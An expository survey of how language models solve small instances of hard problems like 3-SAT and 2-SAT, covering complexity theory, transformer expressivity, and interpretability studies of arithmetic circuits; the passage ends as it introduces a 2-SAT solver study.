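# How Language Models Solve Instances of Computationally Hard Problems: The Evidence from Inside the Networks

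## Hard problems, hard instances and three explanations of success

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These models now solve many instances of satisfiability, Sudoku, route planning and other problem types for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An instance is one concrete question of a problem type, such as a particular formula or map. How the networks solve these instances is less clear. A network may run an algorithm that would work on any instance, apply rules of thumb learned in training, or draw on stored patterns from problems in its training data. We cannot tell which from a test score alone, because two networks could give identical answers on a whole test and still work in different ways.

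### NP-hardness and the worst case

Satisfiability (SAT) is the standard example of a hard problem. Its variables can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins several literals with "or", and a formula joins several clauses with "and". Solving the formula means choosing values for the variables so that every clause contains at least one true literal. In 3-SAT, each clause has three literals.

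Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the clauses. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems that are also in NP are called NP-complete. Deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution is NP-complete, and producing the solution is NP-hard. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both versions in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*. With only two literals per clause, instead of three, the problem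 becomes 2-SAT, which an algorithm can solve in time proportional to the length of the formula, as Cook and Mitchell (1997) note in their survey, *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*.

Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems exists (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it. Even on that assumption, NP-completeness implies little about practice. Cook and Mitchell point out that it implies only that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes an infeasible amount of time on infinitely many inputs, and those inputs could be rare and very long. A single instance or a bounded collection of instances cannot be NP-hard, because a trivially fast program could store the correct answers and print them. A formula with 10 variables, for example, has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible assignments, and an ordinary computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. A network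 that answers every 10-variable formula correctly therefore doesn't contradict anything in complexity theory.

### Easy and hard random formulas

The difficulty of an instance also depends on the algorithm. The classic complete algorithm for SAT is DPLL (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), a backtracking search. It guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences, and undoes the guess when it reaches a contradiction. Whenever a clause has only one literal that could still be true, DPLL makes that literal true before it guesses again. This step is called unit propagation.

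To study typical difficulty, researchers generate formulas at random. They fix a number of variables n and draw m clauses, picking three variables for each and negating each one with probability one half. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) reported that random formulas often seem surprisingly easy to test, and that generating difficult ones requires the right distribution and parameters. The ratio m/n matters most. For formulas with 50 variables, Cook and Mitchell plot the number of DPLL calls against this ratio. Below about 3 clauses per variable, DPLL solves most instances very quickly. Above about 6, they are only moderately harder. Difficulty peaks steeply between these ratios, in the hard region, where the accuracy of language models also drops. Over the same range, the share of formulas that have a solution falls from nearly all to nearly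 none, and difficulty peaks near the ratio at which half of them have one.

The rough explanation is that a formula with few clauses has many solutions, and most guesses lead to one. With very many clauses, a wrong guess produces a contradiction almost at once. Near the middle, the search can make many more guesses after a wrong one before it reaches a contradiction, and it then has to undo them all.

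The fall in satisfiability becomes steeper as the number of variables grows. Satisfiability must fall because adding clauses drives the expected number of solutions towards zero. A fixed assignment makes a random clause false only if all three literals are false, which has probability 1/8, so a random formula with n variables and cn clauses has an expected 2^n · (7/8)^(cn) solutions. As n grows, this tends to zero if c exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, so almost no large random formula above that ratio has a solution. The real threshold is lower, at 4.267 clauses per variable. There, the expected number of solutions still grows like 1.13^n, although about half of the formulas have no solution, because a minority of formulas have so many solutions that they raise the average.

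The figure of 4.267 comes from the cavity method of statistical physics. In *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina describe the method as heuristic and the value as a conjecture, which they support by checking that the method's assumptions are consistent with one another. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) reports large sampling experiments with up to 375 variables and, assuming monotonicity, puts the threshold at 4.262 or lower. The difference doesn't matter for tests on language models, since with 10 variables the ratio of clauses to variables can only change in steps of 0.1.

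Size matters at least as much as the ratio. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements in which the work done by a refined DPLL solver on n variables grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the threshold and 2^(n/68) at higher ratios. These expressions give about 1.5 million and 59 at 400 variables, but 1.4 and 1.1 at 10 variables. Fits this loose should not be extrapolated to so few variables, but they do suggest that a small formula in the hard region is hard only compared with formulas of the same size at other ratios. Difficulty also depends on the solver. DPLL and its variants are impractically slow on many threshold formulas with far more than 400 variables. WalkSAT, a randomised method that starts from a complete assignment and keeps flipping variables in violated clauses, solved about half of the threshold formulas with 2,000 variables in roughly an hour each, though it cannot prove that a formula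 has no solution. Even in the easy region, rare formulas take DPLL extremely long.

All this is compatible with NP-hardness, but the claim that a model "solves an NP-hard problem" is hard to interpret without the sizes of the instances and their ratios of clauses to variables. Some random formulas with thousands of variables and tens of thousands of clauses can be solved with no more than two or three backtracks.

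### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally defines the parts described here. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A fixed number of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention step and an MLP step. In the attention step, each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it. The weights depend on how well its "query" vector matches the "key" vectors at those positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. This running vector, which every layer reads and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last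 layer, the model computes the next token from the vector at the final position.

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next token. To write a longer text, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes this way before its answer and can use as input for later tokens.

Theorists measure the power of a forward pass by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and with numerical precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, stays within the class TC0, which consists of circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The proof simulates each layer with a few levels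 of gates, using majority gates for the averaging in attention, and stacks the levels. Since the number of layers is fixed, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Backtracking search is poorly suited to a circuit of constant depth, because each guess depends on the outcome of the previous one.

TC0 lies inside P, so if a forward pass could decide every 3-SAT formula of every length, P would equal NP. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists have not yet ruled out even that TC0 equals P. The usual claim that one pass cannot carry out long serial computations therefore rests, for most tasks, on a widely held belief rather than a proof.

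A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because each written token brings another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. The gain depends on the number of tokens. If that number grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model remains in TC0. With polynomially many tokens, one idealised type of transformer recognises exactly the problems in P, and with no bound on the tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps suffice for any function that a circuit with T gates can compute. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out, however, that NP-hard problems have no chains of thought of polynomial length unless P = NP.

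These theorems predict rather little about how a particular model will do on particular formulas. They are asymptotic, and *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) notes that a result of this kind concerns how the budget must scale, "not what a finite model does" at one given size. A network of ordinary depth may have ample capacity for a formula with 10 variables. The positive results also concern only what some setting of the weights could do, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes that they do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its written steps well.

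The limits also apply only to the worst case. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of serial task. A task is inherently serial if no constant-depth circuit answers every input correctly. It is average-case serial if every such circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of inputs once the inputs are long enough. On a task that is only inherently serial, a model without a chain can still be right on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. The paper's exact ceilings are for products in finite groups, not satisfiability. Random 3-SAT away from the threshold shows how much worst-case and average difficulty can differ. A circuit that answers "yes" when the ratio of clauses to variables is below 3 and "no" when it is above 6 would be right about almost every large formula in those two ranges. Hazra and colleagues likewise consider worst-case bounds to be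 of limited relevance to average difficulty, so they measure accuracy across the ratios instead.

### Three explanations, and one in between

A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer on every instance of any size, given enough time and memory. A learned heuristic is a rule, acquired in training, that often gives a right or good answer but carries no guarantee. A memorised pattern is a stored link from a familiar problem, wording or fragment to an answer or a solution method. Consider how each would deal with this formula:

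(A or B or C) and (A or B or not C) and (A or not B or C) and (not A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

DPLL is a general algorithm. Suppose it guesses that A is false. The last two clauses then hold, which leaves (B or C), (B or not C) and (not B or C). If it next guesses that B is false, one clause requires C to be true and another requires it to be false, so the search undoes the guess and makes B true. The clause (not B or C) then forces C to be true, and the answer is A false, B true, C true.

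A heuristic might instead give each variable the value that suits most of its occurrences. A and B each occur three times plain and twice negated, and C occurs four times plain and once negated, so the heuristic makes all three true, which also satisfies the formula. If a sixth clause, (not A or not B or not C), is added, A and B each occur three times plain and three times negated. A heuristic that breaks ties in favour of true still makes all three variables true, which violates the new clause, while the search finds the same correct answer as before.

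The network could draw on memory in several ways. The formula, or a puzzle with the same structure, may have appeared in the training data with its solution. Or the network may have stored a fragment, such as the rule that two clauses which differ only in the sign of C reduce to the two literals they share. That rule gives (A or B) at once, but the network would still have to solve the rest of the formula.

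A fourth possibility, easily mistaken for a general algorithm, is a fixed-size procedure. It is exact up to a certain instance size but needs a larger network beyond it. For instance, a network could contain eight detectors, one for each assignment of three variables, and have each detector check whether any clause rules its assignment out. For the example formula, three assignments would pass this check. The network would be right about every three-variable formula, but for four variables it would need sixteen detectors.

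A procedure that works only up to a fixed input size need not try every assignment. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a seven-layer transformer that decides every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen number of variables and clauses by writing out a backtracking search. It represents each clause and the current assignment as vectors of zeros and ones, so that their dot product counts the true literals in the clause, and attention lets it examine all clauses in a single pass. For 20 variables, the guaranteed bound on the chain of thought is about 42 million steps, but the chain stayed below 500 tokens on the random formulas they tried near the threshold. The search method has no size limit, but this transformer does, because its width depends on the number of variables and small errors in attention prevent one fixed set of weights from handling ever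 larger formulas.

The explanations lead to different expectations when the test changes.

| Explanation | Fresh instances of the same size | Larger instances | Reworded instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| General algorithm | Correct | Correct while time and memory last, at rising cost | Correct, provided the network extracts the same formula |
| Fixed-size procedure | Correct up to its size limit | Errors beyond the limit | As for a general algorithm |
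| Learned heuristic | Correct at a rate that depends on how the instances arise | Correct where the same regularity holds, often less accurate | Little change if the rule works on the formula, errors if it relies on surface features |
| Memorised pattern | Correct where the instance resembles stored material | Correct where stored fragments or methods still apply | Errors where new wording hides the familiar problem |

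Hazra and colleagues, for example, reword a formula by turning each variable into a dish and each clause into a guest, who is content if the order includes a dish he likes or leaves out one he dislikes. The logic does not change, but a model that relies on the formula's appearance can no longer use it.

Larger instances have received the most formal treatment. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) count a task as captured when a transformer trained on instances up to some size keeps its accuracy at every larger size with only a small amount of further training. That amount may grow as the logarithm of the size. They allow the extra training because attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs, so even a correct procedure may need recalibration. They observed capture for sorting and simple string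 matching, but not for shortest paths in a graph or maximum flow, although the last two also have efficient algorithms.

That allowance also shows why the table is not enough to decide a case. A model that fails on larger formulas may be using a fixed-size procedure, a heuristic, or a general method that attention carries out less precisely at that size, and a model that fails on reworded formulas may have misread the text. Researchers therefore also look inside the network, using probes to read properties from its activations and patching to swap part of its internal state between runs.

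### Why the network cannot look up whole formulas

Except at the smallest sizes, a model that does well on fresh random formulas cannot be looking up complete instances from its training set, because there are too many possible formulas. With 10 variables, there are 120 ways to pick three of them and 8 ways to place the negations, which makes 960 possible clauses. A formula at the threshold has about 43 clauses, and there are more than 10^75 ways to choose 43 different clauses from 960, even ignoring their order. If the network treated formulas as the same whenever renaming variables or swapping true and false turns one into the other, the total would shrink by a factor of at most 3.7 billion, leaving more than 10^65. A training set of a trillion formulas would cover a negligible part of either number.

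The argument depends on the number of variables. Three variables allow only 8 possible clauses and 256 sets of clauses, few enough for any network to store with their answers. Success on the worked example above would therefore not show how the network solved it.

In an experimental counterpart, Pan and colleagues trained small language models on 500,000 formulas with written-out backtracking searches and tested them on new formulas. They kept the ratio of clauses to variables between 4.1 and 4.4 so that the models could not use it as a shortcut to the verdict. One test set consisted of pairs of formulas that differed in a single literal, one with a solution and one without. The models gave the right verdict more than 99 per cent of the time on sizes within the training range, but accuracy fell drastically when formulas had more variables than those in training. Lookup cannot explain the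 high accuracy on new formulas, and a general algorithm fits poorly with the drop on larger ones. Something like a fixed-size procedure fits both results, although behaviour alone cannot establish that the models use one.

A network could, however, memorize facts about parts of formulas. The 960 clauses form only 460,320 pairs, and a network could meet every pair in training and store what follows from each. It could also store methods, such as starting with the variable that occurs most often, or a standard way to approach any puzzle about guests and dishes. Such memories can help it correctly solve a formula that nobody has written down before.

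### Where the work happens

A language model can find an answer in a single forward pass, in its chain of thought, or by calling an external solver. In a single forward pass, the network goes from formula to answer within its layers, so any algorithm it runs must fit within a fixed number of them. In a chain of thought, the written tokens carry the intermediate results. The transformer of Pan and colleagues uses both, since each forward pass checks all the clauses at once and the text records guesses and backtracking.

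He and colleagues prove that any accuracy a model achieves beyond what constant-depth circuits can reach must come from the content of its chain, and that a single pass is enough to read the answer from a completed chain. They also tested open reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains before they answer, on competition mathematics. Erasing the chains lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorems do not require the chain to be an honest or even a readable account of the reasoning.

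The external solver belongs in a different category. Wang and Roth, in *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*, compared methods on four NP-hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem with time windows. The most reliable method used the model to translate the description into structured data, then passed the data to a conventional algorithm. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had models write solver programs for 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances. GPT-5.3-Codex got 63 per cent of the instances right when it wrote its own search algorithm in plain Python, and 70 per cent when it only stated the constraints and left the search to OR-Tools, an established solver library. The same change raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 29 to 44 per cent.

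In such a set-up the solver's code does the guessing and backtracking, just as it would if a person had typed in the constraints, and any guarantee of correctness comes from that code. The network only translates the problem, so examining its internals would reveal, at best, how it translates. Much the same is true when the model writes the search program itself, because the Python interpreter carries out the search. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the network's own forward passes produce every token. Tests of how a network solves problems therefore have to exclude solvers, and in the direct-reasoning condition Wang and Roth told their models not to write code.

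## How interpretability methods tell the explanations apart

Addition and subtraction are useful for testing interpretability methods because we know the right answer to every question and at least one exact way to reach it. They aren't NP-hard, since the school method needs only a few steps per digit. But a network that correctly continues "226 − 68 =" could be following an algorithm, combining rules of thumb or recalling a stored answer, and the same is true of a network that solves an instance of an NP-hard problem. Researchers have studied arithmetic with most of the tools used on harder problems and have found very different mechanisms in different networks.

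### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that tests whether a network's activations contain information about some property. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, and record the activation vector at one layer and token position each time. They then train the probe to predict the property from the vector, and test it on new inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, to pick the answer to an arithmetic question out of 1,000 candidates. The probes were accurate only at the last position, the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards.

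A successful probe shows where in the network the answer is available, but a network that had memorised the answer could pass the same test. It also doesn't show whether later layers use what the probe reads. For example, a probe might detect that the first number is greater than 200 even if the rest of the network doesn't use this information. Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy. A sensible control is to train the same probe on a randomised copy of the network and compare the results.

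A probe alone therefore can't rule out any of the three explanations. It is most informative about intermediate values. If a network holds the carry from the units column before it answers, simple lookup becomes less likely, because looking up a stored answer doesn't require a carry.

A language model converts its final residual-stream vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies this last step to a vector from an earlier point in the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. A clear result shows what the vector would contribute if it went straight to the output, but later layers may change or override that contribution. A vector that only later layers use may not give a high score to any sensible token. The lens can't rule out an explanation for the whole network, but it can count against whole-answer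 lookup at a particular neuron, for instance if the neuron raises the scores of every answer between 150 and 180.

Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, but with a sparse autoencoder they don't. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, called features, which it selects from a large learned dictionary. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name what they have in common, such as "sums that end in 9". If they succeed, the activations contain a feature people can describe, but the network may not use it as a variable in its computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that sparse autoencoders also find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. All three explanations therefore remain open until researchers test the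 feature with an experiment.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as a sequence of three runs. For example, the sums 555 + 448 = 1003 and 550 + 443 = 993 have the same last digit, but only the first produces a carry from the units column. The researchers first run the network on 555 + 448 and store its activations, then do the same for 550 + 443. In the third run, they give the network 555 + 448 again but replace one component's activation with its value from the other sum. If the output shifts towards 993, the answer depends on information in that component. This replacement tests whether the component is necessary. The reverse, inserting its value from 555 + 448 into a run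 on 550 + 443, tests whether it is sufficient.

What such a result means depends on the choice of inputs. Two unrelated sums can differ in every digit, so a patch between them would exchange many pieces of information at once. With well-matched pairs, a patch can exchange only the carry. If the network then produces exactly the answer that the new carry implies, that is strong evidence that it computes with carries rather than looking up the whole question. If the exchange doesn't have the predicted effect, that counts against the proposed algorithm. Patching doesn't show whether the same component plays the same role on untested inputs, or whether the information also passes through other parts of the network.

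Ablation removes a component's contribution. Researchers set its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input, and measure how much performance drops. These variants can lead to opposite conclusions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, so the network needed these neurons, but as far as the test could detect, they carried no information about the particular question. Zeroing alone could have suggested that they held the fact in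 question.

When ablating a component has no effect, the result is just as hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate. Ablation is more useful for finding which inputs a component matters for. If removing it harms accuracy only on sums with long chains of carries, the network probably doesn't store each sum separately. The component could still implement either a heuristic for such sums or a step that an algorithm needs only for them.

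### A bag of heuristics in pretrained models

Nikankin and colleagues combined probes, patching, ablation and the logit lens to study the pretrained models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had the form "226 − 68 =" and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and integer division. Each number was small enough to be a single token.

To find the circuit, the researchers took 100 prompts per operation that the model answered correctly and paired each with a random other prompt. For example, a prompt whose answer is 158 could be paired with "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell and that of the other answer rose. In Llama3-8B, few attention heads mattered. Three of them served all four operations, copying the first number, the operator and the second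 number to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer.

They then tested whether this circuit was enough on its own by replacing every other component's output with its average over all arithmetic prompts. The score NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, and faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(all ablated)) / (NL(full model) − NL(all ablated))

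The average was 0.96, but the circuit may not have answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly, since the right answer's logit can be close to the highest without being the highest.

In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness on any one operation. The researchers plotted the activation of these neurons for every pair of numbers and often found simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to even numbers, to results with a particular remainder, to certain digits in certain places, or to two equal numbers. In a logit lens analysis, many neurons that respond to a combination of both numbers also raised the logits of the matching answers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead. A few such rules can narrow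 down the answer. For example, only 158, 168 and 178 lie between 150 and 180 and end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

A matching program assigned 91 per cent of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule picked out at least 60 per cent of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. The researchers compiled the list of rules by inspecting neurons and acknowledge that it is limited to patterns people can recognise. The 91 per cent figure shows that the rules describe when most of these neurons activate, but ablation is needed to show that the network relies on the neurons.

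Zeroing all neurons of one rule type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on prompts the rule type applied to, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several types of rule support each answer. In another experiment, the researchers selected neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing random heuristic neurons reduced it far less. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

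Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics". They argue that the models don't rely on memorised answers, because each neuron responds to a pattern that many questions share, and a correct answer requires several neurons together. They also argue against a robust algorithm, because these neurons act as an unordered collection of rules, and the model makes mistakes. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right, but only 84 per cent of multiplications. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the questions it got wrong than to those it got right, but on the wrong ones their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

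The patterns of the neurons are better evidence here than the mistakes, because a network that carried out the right algorithm imprecisely would also make mistakes. The tokens may matter too, since column addition works digit by digit but these models read 226 as one unit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J got only 30 and 23 per cent of additions right, and the researchers looked for circuits on correctly answered prompts, so their account of these two models covers a minority of additions.

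### An exact carry procedure in small transformers

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, studied networks that do read single digits. The researchers trained 46 small transformers from scratch on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Early models failed on long chains of carries, so they made such sums much more common in the training data. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million questions. Stored answers cannot explain this accuracy, because there are 10 billion possible five-digit additions and each training run used at most about 4 million examples.

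The models write their answers from left to right, which makes carries difficult. The first digit of 555 + 448 depends on the rightmost column, so the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes that digit. Quirke and colleagues derived a procedure from the models' internals that does this exactly. Each column gets one of three carry values:

- 0 if its two digits add up to 8 or less
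- 1 if they add up to 10 or more
- U (uncertain) if they add up to 9, because the column then passes on a carry only if it receives one

The units column never receives a carry, so a sum of 9 there has the carry value 0 instead of U. To combine the value X of a column with the value Y from its right, the procedure takes Y if X is U and keeps X otherwise. For 555 + 448, the carry values from left to right are U, U and 1. They combine to 1, so the answer starts with 1. The hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9 plus a carry of 1, which gives the digit 0, and the units column gives 3, so the result is 1003.

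All 27 accurate models that could add contained the parts this procedure requires, though the attention heads responsible differed between models. In four of the models, the researchers also tested the carry by patching. Exchanging only the carry that decided a digit changed exactly that digit, while exchanging activations between sums with the same carry left it unchanged. Neither stored answers nor a loose collection of range rules would predict such a specific effect. In a five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 nodes (heads or MLPs at particular positions) and replacing the rest with their average values preserved 94 per cent of the accuracy, while keeping a random set of the same size preserved none. The figure for the 48 nodes fell to 62 per cent when the researchers replaced the rest with values from other inputs instead.

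The study also shows that ablating nodes one at a time can miss important ones. In a six-digit model trained on both operations, the nodes that ablation had identified preserved about half the accuracy or less on subtraction. Several heads in the last layer delivered the "borrow", the equivalent of a carry. Single ablations had missed these heads because removing any one of them had little effect. Patching them as a group changed the affected digit every time. Restoring about ten missing nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94 per cent.

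The procedure works for numbers of any length, but each transformer learned it for only one, so each is best classed as a fixed-size procedure. Quirke and colleagues make no claims about large language models. They cite a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found lookup tables and estimates of magnitude instead. Size is only one possible reason for the difference, because the small and pretrained models also differ in their tokens, their training data and how many other tasks they perform.

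### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

A large enough set of heuristics may not differ from an algorithm. Suppose a network had 31 perfectly reliable detectors, one for each possible remainder when the answer is divided by 7, 11 or 13. Together, they would identify every answer from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 and no two numbers in that range share all three remainders. Each detector would be as simple as those that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and their list of possible rules includes remainders for all three divisors. Yet the full set would be an exact fixed-size procedure. On this view, heuristics can be the parts of an algorithm, much as simple logic gates are the parts of a computer that runs an exact program. The carry procedure also consists of simple checks, such as whether two digits add up to 9.

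One counterargument is that an algorithm has an order of steps and reuses them. The carry rule is the same for every column, so it also covers longer numbers. The 31 detectors would respond identically to 1,001 and 0, and would need a new divisor to go further. "Bag of heuristics" also risks becoming an empty description. If any simple function counts as a heuristic, every network is a bag of heuristics and no experiment could show otherwise. To be testable, the claim needs limits, for example on how many other rules each rule may depend on.

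For a fixed range of numbers, the difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. But the one in Llama3-8B is not an exact procedure even within its range, because some neurons don't activate on prompts that fit their rule.

### Several explanations for the same network

Even a careful experiment may not single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a tiny network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two formulas for XOR are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (not A and B)", which have different intermediate values.

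The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. An algorithm counted as a match if changing one of its intermediate values had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Both algorithms matched perfectly in many different places. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't identify a single answer. Larger networks had even more explanations, although training a network on several functions at once reduced their number.

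Méloux and colleagues caution that tiny networks may not be representative, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the language model GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they searched for circuits while penalising overlap with those they had already found. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and each achieved 100 per cent accuracy with all other connections set to zero. However, when Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the full network, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, although more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. A circuit that can do a task in isolation therefore may not be able to do it when the rest of the network is active.

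Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Patching in activations from a question about the first step alone made the models prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, and often a few of the neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 question-and-model combinations where patching all 12 neurons had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it. Several separate groups of neurons may therefore each be able to cause the same answer.

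One reply is that different circuits can be versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but they worked about equally well on all the tokens, and activations from one group of tokens could replace those from another. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use two distinct rules, so the Pythia result does not simply reflect an inability to detect such differences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how circuit-based claims change with the choice of analysis. It treats the possibility of a shared mechanism as the strongest objection to its design.

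This reply makes differences in wiring less worrying, but it doesn't help with the XOR network, where the competing explanations had different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for many purposes, but it helps us choose between an algorithm and a heuristic only if the predictions cover inputs on which the two disagree. For NP-hard problems, such inputs can be hard to find or use.

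### Small instances of NP-hard problems

All correct SAT solvers give the same verdict on every formula. Their running times differ, but a single forward pass, with its fixed depth, offers no running time to compare. Researchers have to rely on errors and intermediate values, and on small formulas even these may not separate the candidates. Consider again this formula:

(A or B or C) and (A or B or not C) and (A or not B or C) and (not A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

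C is true in every solution. A network that tests all eight assignments would find C true in the three that satisfy the formula. One that combines clauses could derive (A or C) and (not A or C), then C. One that only counts would find four unnegated occurrences of C and one negated. A probe for "C must be true" could succeed in all three networks, and patching that value could change the answer in each.

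With three variables, counting is an exact test. Each possible clause rules out one assignment, so in a formula that has a solution and no repeated clauses, C must be true exactly when it occurs plain four times. Counting can fail with a fourth variable. If we add the clauses (not C or A or D), (not C or A or not D), (not C or B or D) and (not C or B or not D), C must still be true, but it now occurs five times negated and only four times plain, so a rule that follows the majority would get it wrong.

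Larger formulas would distinguish between more of the candidate procedures, but a network may no longer solve them, as happened with the small models of Pan and colleagues. The formulas a network can solve may therefore be so small that many procedures give the same answer.

It helps to write down rival algorithms and their intermediate steps before looking inside the network. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a research programme of this kind, called AlgEval. It would build a library of basic operations, simple tasks that require them, and known mechanisms that implement them. Researchers would then study how models combine these operations and use ablation to check their role. The main example is finding a route through a graph. Breadth-first search examines every place one step away before any place two steps away, while depth-first search follows one path until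 it has to turn back. The two can return the same route on a small map, but they visit places in a different order, which might be visible in attention patterns and hidden states. The programme also allows for the possibility that a network uses heuristics or has compressed frequent inferences into a learned function.

Matching one of these algorithms would not be enough to show that a network uses it, because the XOR network matched both of its candidates perfectly. The rival algorithms must also fit worse on the same test, and a network with random weights should fail that test. Researchers who studied 2-SAT went further and stated four axioms that a valid explanation must satisfy.

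## 2-SAT: a small transformer that tests every assignment

2-SAT is the version of satisfiability with two literals per clause. Unlike 3-SAT, it has several known polynomial-time algorithms that a network could learn, and researchers can compare the network's internal steps with them. 2-SAT formulas also look almost the same as 3-SAT formulas, so 2-SAT is a convenient first case for studying networks that solve satisfiability.

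In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The network classifies each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable in a single forward pass. It classified 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly.

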